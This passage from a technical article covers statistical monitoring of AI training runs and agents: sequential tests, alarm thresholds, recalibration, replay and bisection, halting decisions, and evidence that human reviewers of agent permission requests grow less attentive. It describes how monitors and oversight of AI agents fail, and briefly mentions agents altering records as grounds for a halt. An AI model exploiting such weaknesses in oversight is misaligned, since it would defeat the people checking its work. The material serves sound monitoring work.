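| Rerun | Score | *x* | SPRT total | CUSUM | E-process wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 32.8% | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 35.8% | −1.7 | −2.3: "sound" | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 33.4% | −0.1 | – | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 31.6% | 1.1 | – | 1.1 | 0.27 |
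| 6 | 32.8% | 0.3 | – | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 31.0% | 1.5 | – | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 32.2% | 0.7 | – | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 31.6% | 1.1 | – | 4.7: alarm | 10 |
| 10 | 31.0% | 1.5 | – | 6.2 | 45: alarm |

A 1% rule wouldn't flag any of these scores alone, since its lower limit is 30.1%. CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth faulty rerun and the e-process at the sixth. The SPRT has already stopped with a correct decision about the first three reruns, so it can't detect a fault that starts later. The SPRT suits a question that needs one answer, such as whether a new version of an agent is worse, while CUSUM suits continuous monitoring.

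The e-process was slower because it had lost 91% of its wealth before the bug appeared. Restarting it regularly fixes this. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes these restarted versions, called e-detectors. They guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one.

With a *k* of 0.5 and an *h* of 4, CUSUM on average raises a false alarm about once in 340 sound reruns and detects a drop of one standard deviation after about eight reruns. The 1% rule for single reruns raises a false alarm once in 100 sound reruns and takes about 17 reruns to detect the same drop. Raising *h* to 5 nearly triples the time between CUSUM's false alarms, to about 930 reruns, and adds only two reruns to the delay. In general, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the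 threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it, as *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) sets out.

### Tests for pass-or-fail results

The SPRT also works on single attempts at a task. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent should pass 90% of the time, and the team wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, to the total, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. With the same boundaries as before, the test clears the agent after 20 passes in a row or flags it after five failures in a row.

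Bhardwaj gives the expected number of attempts as 52 for a sound agent and 34 for a worse one, but the paper's formula gives about 54 in both cases. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100 attempts, so the SPRT needs roughly half as many. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, the SPRT reduced the number of attempts by 78%. The reduction could be that large because the agents almost always passed.

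For an e-process, pass-or-fail results don't require any assumption about a bell curve. Li uses factors of the form

*e* = 1 + *λ* × (*q*₀ − *g*)

Here *g* is the result, scaled from 0 to 1, *q*₀ is its normal average, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The bet can change over time but must depend only on earlier results. If the coding model normally solves 34% of problems and *λ* is 1, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.34 and each success multiplies it by 0.34. While the success rate stays at 34%, the average factor is 0.66 × 1.34 + 0.34 × 0.34 = 1, as the guarantee requires.

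With enough data, an e-process will detect even a tiny difference. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) therefore includes a tolerance. Its test gives the same prompts to two models, scores the answers for some behaviour and bets that the scores differ by more than the tolerance. The tolerance serves the same purpose as the margin in an equivalence test, and the team should likewise choose it beforehand.

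### Delays and false alarms in practice

Recent experiments show that these tests can be fast, but that their false alarm rates depend heavily on the calibration data. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, applied CUSUM to the fine-tuning of a 600-million-parameter language model. For each of three seeds, Wang trained the model for 300 steps, then continued from that checkpoint in one sound way and three harmful ones. The harmful versions used too high a learning rate, repeated the same eight examples, or switched to mathematics problems at a raised learning rate. Every ten steps, Wang calculated five statistics of the model's internal activations and tested each for rises and falls.

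CUSUM detected all nine harmful runs within 10 to 60 steps. But when Wang calibrated it on the sound runs from two seeds and tested it on the sound run from the third, it raised a false alarm all three times, after 60, 450 and 460 steps. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate of ten tests to 5% requires a rate of 0.5% for each, and two calibration runs are too few to verify that. A simpler rule, which flagged a run when its loss on held-out text rose three standard deviations above normal, detected every harmful run within 30 steps and raised no false alarms. A more elaborate monitor should have to outperform a simple one like this on sound runs not used to calibrate it.

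Li's e-process did better, raising false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams against a target of at most 10%. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version that graded slightly more generously, the e-process detected the change in 97% of streams of assistant answers and 83% of streams of summaries. The median delay was about 500 answers, or 100 comparisons with human grades. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM that Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, also kept false alarms below 10% but detected this small change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively.

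*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses an e-process to stop agent runs that are likely to fail. After every step, another model estimates the chance of success, and the method compares the estimates so far with those typical of successful and failed runs. Because this comparison is learned from data, the guarantee behind the 1/*α* threshold no longer holds exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest value the e-process reaches in each successful calibration run and set the threshold near the top of these values. This threshold also accounts for repeated checks, whatever the length of the run.

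On HotpotQA, their method was set to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 31% of them, along with 78% of the runs that would have failed. Using the other model's estimates directly stopped 60% of the successful runs. False alarm rates this high may be acceptable for abandoning one attempt that takes little compute, but not for halting a research program.

Stricter targets need more calibration runs. To keep the false alarm rate below *α* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the method needs at least

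*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues split the total target between *α* and *δ* in a ratio of nine to one. At that ratio, a total of 5% takes 116 runs and a total of 1% takes 765.

Sequential tests can also work within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trained a version of CUSUM to detect where a language model starts to state something false. Among the cases it caught, the detector took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 31 for one that judged each token separately at the same false alarm rate. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a false alarm rate of 1%, so better detectors may be possible.

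### Setting thresholds by cost

A false alarm rate of 5% or 1% is only a convention. If a team can estimate what mistakes cost, it can calculate the threshold that makes the expected cost lowest. Let *F* be the cost of a needless halt, *M* the cost of a missed problem and *π* the share of reruns with a problem. Halting is worthwhile if

*π* × *M* × (likelihood of the gap with a problem) > (1 − *π*) × *F* × (likelihood of the gap without one)

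If a problem lowers the score by *D* points and the gap between two sound runs has a standard deviation of *s*, this gives a threshold of

*D*/2 + (*s*²/*D*) × ln((1 − *π*) × *F* / (*π* × *M*))

The table uses *D* = 6 points, *π* = 1% and single runs of the coding model, for which *s*² = 2 × 1.5² = 4.5.

| A missed problem costs as much as | Threshold | Problems caught | False alarms per 1,000 reruns |
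|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless halts | 4.7 points | 73% | 13 |
| 100 needless halts | 3.0 points | 92% | 78 |
| 1,000 needless halts | 1.3 points | 99% | 273 |

With 200 reruns a day, the settings in the last row would produce about 55 false alarms, far more than the reviewers in the earlier example could handle. The formula assumes that every false alarm costs the same, but once the queue is full, each one also delays the response to real problems. Adding runs is better than raising alarms that reviewers will ignore. With four runs on each side, the same costs give a threshold of 2.6 points, which catches nearly every six-point drop and flags only 0.8% of sound reruns.

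Because some errors do more harm than others, one program may need several thresholds. A failed hash check in a deterministic set-up is almost never a false alarm, so it can stop the run at once. A slightly low score on a minor test may deserve only a note. For reinforcement learning, Verma recommends that one worrying signal trigger a warning and save a checkpoint, and that several together, or a hard failure such as an infinite value, stop the run. Low entropy, meaning that the model's choices have become less varied, can be a sign of collapse, but it also happens when a model is learning well. A rule that stops every run with low entropy would therefore stop some of the best runs.

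In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 100 failed training runs and 200 healthy ones, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor, a statistical model of the training curve, caught 41% of the failures. Stopping runs at its alarms would have saved an average of 20% of the compute budget per failed run, but healthy runs would have lost training worth an average of 17% of their budget. If lost training and saved compute are equally valuable, automatic stopping is worthwhile only when more than 0.17/(0.17 + 0.20), or 46%, of runs fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model they tested as a monitor, the threshold is 68%. Pausing a run and resuming it from a checkpoint after a false alarm would lose much less training than abandoning it.

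For agents, *StopLoss* (2026) measures the cost per retained solve, which is the total cost, including monitoring, divided by the number of tasks still solved. Suppose 100 attempts cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. A monitor then stops 20 of the 40 attempts that would have failed and six of the 60 that would have succeeded, all halfway through. The total falls to $87 for 54 successes, or $1.61 each. If the monitor stopped ten of the would-be successes instead of six, each remaining success would cost $1.70, which is more than without the monitor.

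An accurate alarm doesn't help if it comes too late for intervention to work. *RESCUE* (2026) tested whether intervening would have helped by restoring robot-control runs to the moment of the alarm. One monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms did more harm than good. Another was calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate but raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs in the test.

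### When the noise floor moves

Thresholds need recalibrating when the set-up changes, but a careless update can make the check accept the very problems it should catch.

A baseline that is updated after each rerun can hide a slow decline. Suppose a team compares each rerun with the average of the last 20, and a growing bug lowers scores by 0.1 points per rerun. That average stays only about one point above the expected new score, well within the limit of roughly three points. After 100 reruns, the score has fallen by ten points, probably without a convincing alarm. If the team had kept the original baseline, each rerun would have about a 50% chance of falling below the limit after 32 reruns.

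The spread can grow just as gradually. If the estimated standard deviation rises by 5% a month, it is 1.8 times as large after a year, and a threshold of 5.5 points has become 9.8. Comparing each new estimate only with the last one would not reveal this. A direct comparison with the original estimate can also miss it, because with 20 runs in each set, the new standard deviation has to be about 1.5 times the original before the increase is significant at the 5% level.

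Calibrating on a bad run has a more sudden effect. Suppose nine sound runs of the coding model average 34% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a tenth scores 24% because of an undetected bug. The average falls to 33% and the standard deviation rises to 3.5 points. The lower limit for a new rerun, which would be 30.4% with ten sound runs, falls to 24.8%, so a rerun that scored 26% because of a similar bug would pass. Alimoğlu avoided such a mistake when calibrating the test that compared answers by embedding distance. In an early version, the program took settings from the computer it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart, compared with a final threshold of 0.608. Leaving those answers in the calibration data could have raised the threshold enough for almost any answer to pass.

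Removing every flagged run causes the opposite problem. If the team recalibrates only on reruns that passed a 5% rule, it leaves out the sound runs that happened to be extreme, and the estimated standard deviation shrinks by 13%. The false alarm rate then rises to about 9%, and to 11% after another round. Flagged runs that reviewers have cleared therefore belong in the calibration set.

Automatic updating is hardest when conditions and failure rates change together. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor for robot failures that keeps learning after deployment. In most simulations, the monitor falsely flagged 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to its target. The rate was 19% to 37% when several conditions changed at once and failures became common.

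A fixed reference that the change can't affect makes these problems easier to detect. For a judge, Li uses a collection of human-graded answers. The answers and human grades never change, so if the judge's grades for them shift, the judge has changed rather than the product. The collection must be large enough and checked often enough. With 200 answers and a check after every fifth product answer, Li's system correctly attributed all 60 large simulated changes in the judge of assistant answers. With 50 answers and a check after every 20th, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 cases.

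For training, the equivalent is to keep the original calibration runs and regularly repeat a few of them from the same checkpoint. If the repeats show a shift, the team may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it under the new conditions, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) advises. Until the team has enough new runs, it can't know the false alarm rate and should not let the check halt work automatically. The team can measure the check's power by adding known faults, such as a wrong learning rate, to a few test runs and counting how many the new threshold catches.

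## From an alarm to a halt

An alarm shows that a difference is larger than the noise floor usually allows, but not what caused it. The cause may be a real problem, bad luck or a fault in the software that produced the score. A sensible order of investigation protects the evidence first and does cheap checks before expensive ones:

1. Save the state of both runs.
2. Check the measuring equipment, which includes the grader, the logs and any outside services.
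3. Replay the original with its recorded randomness.
4. Make a fixed number of fresh reruns.
5. Find the first difference that changed the outcome.
6. Decide what to stop.

The first step is to save a copy of the run, because a restart can overwrite logs, delete an agent's container or connect the agent to a newer version of a hosted model. The copy should include the checkpoints, random number generator states, transcripts and final files, and the agents involved should not be able to edit it.

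### Faults in the measuring equipment

A faulty grader can give the same wrong score in every replay and rerun, so it makes sense to check the grader before using compute on either. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) reported four such faults in two carefully maintained public rankings of AI agents, HAL and τ²-bench. Liu found them by recalculating results from the published files, without running any agent.

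| What the ranking reported | What the software did | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run (HAL) | Counted some model calls twice | Exactly double in 70 of 134 runs |
| Accuracy of a general-purpose agent (HAL) | Graded 51% of its attempts and stored the rest as failures | 30% instead of 43% |
| Actions the agent took (HAL) | Added the grader's own actions to the agent's record | 68% of 2,334 records |
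| New grades for old runs (τ²-bench) | Applied changed criteria, or rebuilt the test without some of its tools | −7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks, −59 to −82 points on four sets of telecom results |

In the second case, agents changed flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. Across nine models, it trailed an agent built for this test by 13 points on tasks that used the database. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts, the two agents tied. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%.

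All these numbers looked plausible, and no program stopped with an error. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three HAL faults within five weeks. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that reached the grader, because any reader who saw "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have suspected a problem.

An overloaded service can also make a model look weak. In *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026), models took over coding tasks partway through another agent's recorded run. When the team sent requests too quickly, the service refused some of them. After several failed retries, the program submitted the unfinished code from the recording, which looked like an ordinary failed attempt. One model scored zero under these conditions and 0.347 on a clean repeat. The team now limits its request rate and logs infrastructure errors separately from failed attempts. It also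 deletes empty results from overloaded periods, since a restarted program would otherwise treat those tasks as finished.

Several quick checks can reveal such faults:

- Count the results and look at how fast they arrived. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), rate limits cost one run 29% of its results. The program finished early and reported no error.
- Repeat requests that failed. *SilentProbe* (2026) found a provider that returned the error code for an invalid request when it was merely overloaded. An invalid request fails every time, while one that failed because of overload can succeed later.
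- Grade something with a known result. The tests in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) included an empty submission, which outscored the real agent on every headline measure.
- Compare the settings. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same checkpoint scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

### What a replay settles

If the measuring equipment works, the next step is to replay the original run. A mismatch can expose a false record or a hardware error, but a match doesn't rule out luck.

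An agent's replay has to stop if it departs from the record. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues' program raises an error when a command doesn't match the recorded one. If it ran the new command, the model would read a conversation that no longer matched the actual files, and the resulting score would be wrong but plausible.

### Two reruns are not two independent tests

Suppose the coding model's rerun had scored 29% instead of 32%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit for the gap between a single pair of runs is 4.2 points, so the five-point gap from the original 34% raises an alarm. A second rerun scores 29.5%, and its 4.5-point gap from the original also exceeds the limit. If the two tests were independent, sound runs would fail both only 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%).

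But both gaps are measured from the same original run. If its 34% was unusually lucky, most sound reruns will look too low. Each gap has a variance of 2σ², of which σ² comes from the original, so the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. With normally distributed results, both exceed the limit about 0.9% of the time. So when the first alarm is false, a second rerun also exceeds the limit 18% of the time, compared with 5% if the gaps were independent. Five reruns would all exceed the limit about once in 1,200 cases, compared with once in 3.2 million if the gaps were independent.

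Comparing the original with the average of all the reruns counts the original's random error only once. ISO's formula for averages gives a limit of 3.6 points for two reruns. The reruns average 29.25%, which is 4.75 points below the original, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. This calculation is valid if the team planned both reruns from the start. If the team ran the second only because the first raised an alarm, the scores of the original and the first rerun are both likely to be extreme.

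The cleanest way to confirm an alarm is to leave out both of those scores and compare a new run of the original set-up with a new rerun. The table gives the expected numbers for each method in the earlier example of 1,000 reruns, ten of which have a real problem that a single test catches 80% of the time.

| Confirmation | Real problems still flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
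|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Second rerun against the same original | 6.9 | 9.1 | 43% |
| New runs of both set-ups | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

New runs can't replace the replay. If the original agent tested the wrong checkpoint by mistake, a new run of its set-up would probably use the right one. The gap would disappear, and the team would wrongly conclude that the original had been lucky.

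The team also has to choose the number of reruns in advance and count the results of all of them, except those interrupted by infrastructure faults. Suppose a real problem makes each rerun fail 80% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who keeps rerunning until one passes has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of clearing the alarm within five attempts.

### Finding the difference that mattered

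Sound agent runs also diverge early, so it is more useful to find the first difference that changed the outcome. Bisection finds it with few tests. Suppose 64 changes to the training code separate a version that works from one that doesn't. If the version with only the first 32 changes works, the fault is in the last 32. Otherwise, it is in the first 32. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough.

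Yu, Bukharin and colleagues used bisection to find the step at which a successful agent first solved its task. For each step they checked, they replayed the run up to that point in a fresh container and ran the task's tests on the code. They checked the final code first, so they could rule out a run that hadn't solved the task after one check.

Bisection assumes that once the result changes, it stays changed. If an agent breaks the code at step 10, repairs it at step 20 and breaks it again at step 50, the search may find either break. Testing every step avoids this but takes longer.

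When outcomes are random, each test needs several attempts. Suppose an agent fails a task after 32 steps. Before its decisive mistake it would have succeeded 60% of the time, but afterward only 10% of the time. An investigator restores the state after step 16 and lets the agent continue 20 times with fresh randomness. If at least seven attempts succeed, the mistake probably came later. Repeating this test on the remaining steps, halving them each round, takes five rounds and 100 attempts, compared with 640 for testing every step, and has at least a 97% chance of finding the mistake. With only ten attempts per round and a threshold of four successes, the chance of choosing the wrong half at least once could be as high as 25%. If many small mistakes gradually lowered the chance of success, there is no single decisive step.

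### How much to stop

A halt should cover only the work that the suspected fault could affect.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the result | One unconfirmed gap in a noisy score | All work, but later results that use this one carry the flag too |
| Pause the experiment | A failed exact replay, or a gap that new runs confirm | Work that doesn't use its result |
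| Stop dependent work | A confirmed fault in a checkpoint, dataset or result that other experiments use | Unrelated experiments |
| Halt the program | A serious fault in something every experiment shares, such as the grader, or signs that agents altered records | The investigation |

Many alarms at once can justify a stronger response than any of them alone. If a program averages two independent false alarms a day, eight or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 900 days. Such a burst suggests a shared cause, such as a software update. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar rule for single sessions of its coding agent. Auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

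### Halting before or after the check

The case for halting first is strongest when agents quickly build on one another's results, or when the next step cannot be reversed, such as deleting data or releasing a model. Another reason to halt is that evidence may disappear, but saving a copy prevents this without a halt.

The case against is that most unconfirmed alarms may be false, so halting for each one would mostly stop sound experiments.

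Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the hourly loss from continuing if it is, and *C* the hourly cost of stopping sound work. Halting first is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If continuing would waste only as much machine time as a needless halt, *L* equals *C*, and halting first makes sense only if the alarm is more likely real than false. When the chance that it is real is 14%, as in the first row of the confirmation table, halting first makes sense only if continuing does more than six times as much harm per hour as stopping. At 72%, it makes sense even if continuing does only half as much harm as stopping.

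Stopping only dependent work reduces *C*, especially if the machines can switch to other experiments. So even when a full halt isn't reasonable, it is often reasonable to pause that work automatically for a short time while a program checks the grader and replays the original. The pause needs a time limit and a named person to review it, or it can become a long halt without anyone deciding on one.

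### How people respond to frequent alarms

Hospitals have studied false alarms for longer than AI developers have. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that experts reviewed, 88.8% were false. Many true alarms didn't call for action either, since 93% of 168 genuine episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, were too short to need treatment.

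Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity to frequent alarms, contributed to the death. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before their hospital introduced a manual on managing them, and to 46.9% afterward, still less than half.

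Making alarms easier to check may help more. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses responded to important alarms in a median of 3.3 minutes with a smartwatch that helped them prioritize, and 8.1 minutes without it. Drew and colleagues also recommend using more of the available signals. If one sensor indicates that the heart has stopped but the blood pressure still rises and falls with each beat, the alarm is false. The same principle applies to checking the grader before acting on a low score.

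These figures don't transfer directly to AI research. A nurse hears alarms while caring for patients and may have seconds to react, but a reviewer of experiments usually receives a written report and has much longer. The hospital evidence supports the general warning that people stop responding to alarms that are rarely useful, but it can't show how many alarms a research team can handle.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes numerical targets from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, two guides to alarms in plants such as refineries. An operator should receive about one alarm per ten minutes on average and no more than ten in any ten-minute period. The system should spend less than 1% of its time in an "alarm flood", when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

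The average is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the effect. This reasoning applies to AI research better than the number itself does. A reviewer who needs two hours per alarm can handle at most four in an eight-hour day, so the alarm budget has to stay within that limit. The guidance also recommends starting with "bad actors", the few alarms that go off often and unnecessarily. A research team can likewise start by fixing the checks that produce most of its false alarms.

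The closest evidence comes from people who approve AI agents' actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

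Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own code. The decline within sessions is still a reason to limit how many alarms one person reviews in a row.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of single actions, though plans may also give people more to disagree with. Single requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but can hide any code. An alarm about a rerun should therefore explain what is at stake, including the size of the gap, the limit, the result of the replay and the work that depends on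 the result.

Evidence from real projects also supports this but is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. Experience also doesn't always reduce oversight. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

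Permission requests appear before ordinary actions, whether or not anything looks wrong, so a reviewer may take an alarm more seriously, at least until most alarms turn out to be false. If a check catches 80% of real problems but reviewers dismiss half of its true alarms, only 40% of problems lead to action. A team can measure how often reviewers dismiss true alarms by occasionally adding a known fault to the review queue, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Even if reviewers catch all of 20 planted faults, they could be missing up to about 14% of faults, at 95% confidence.
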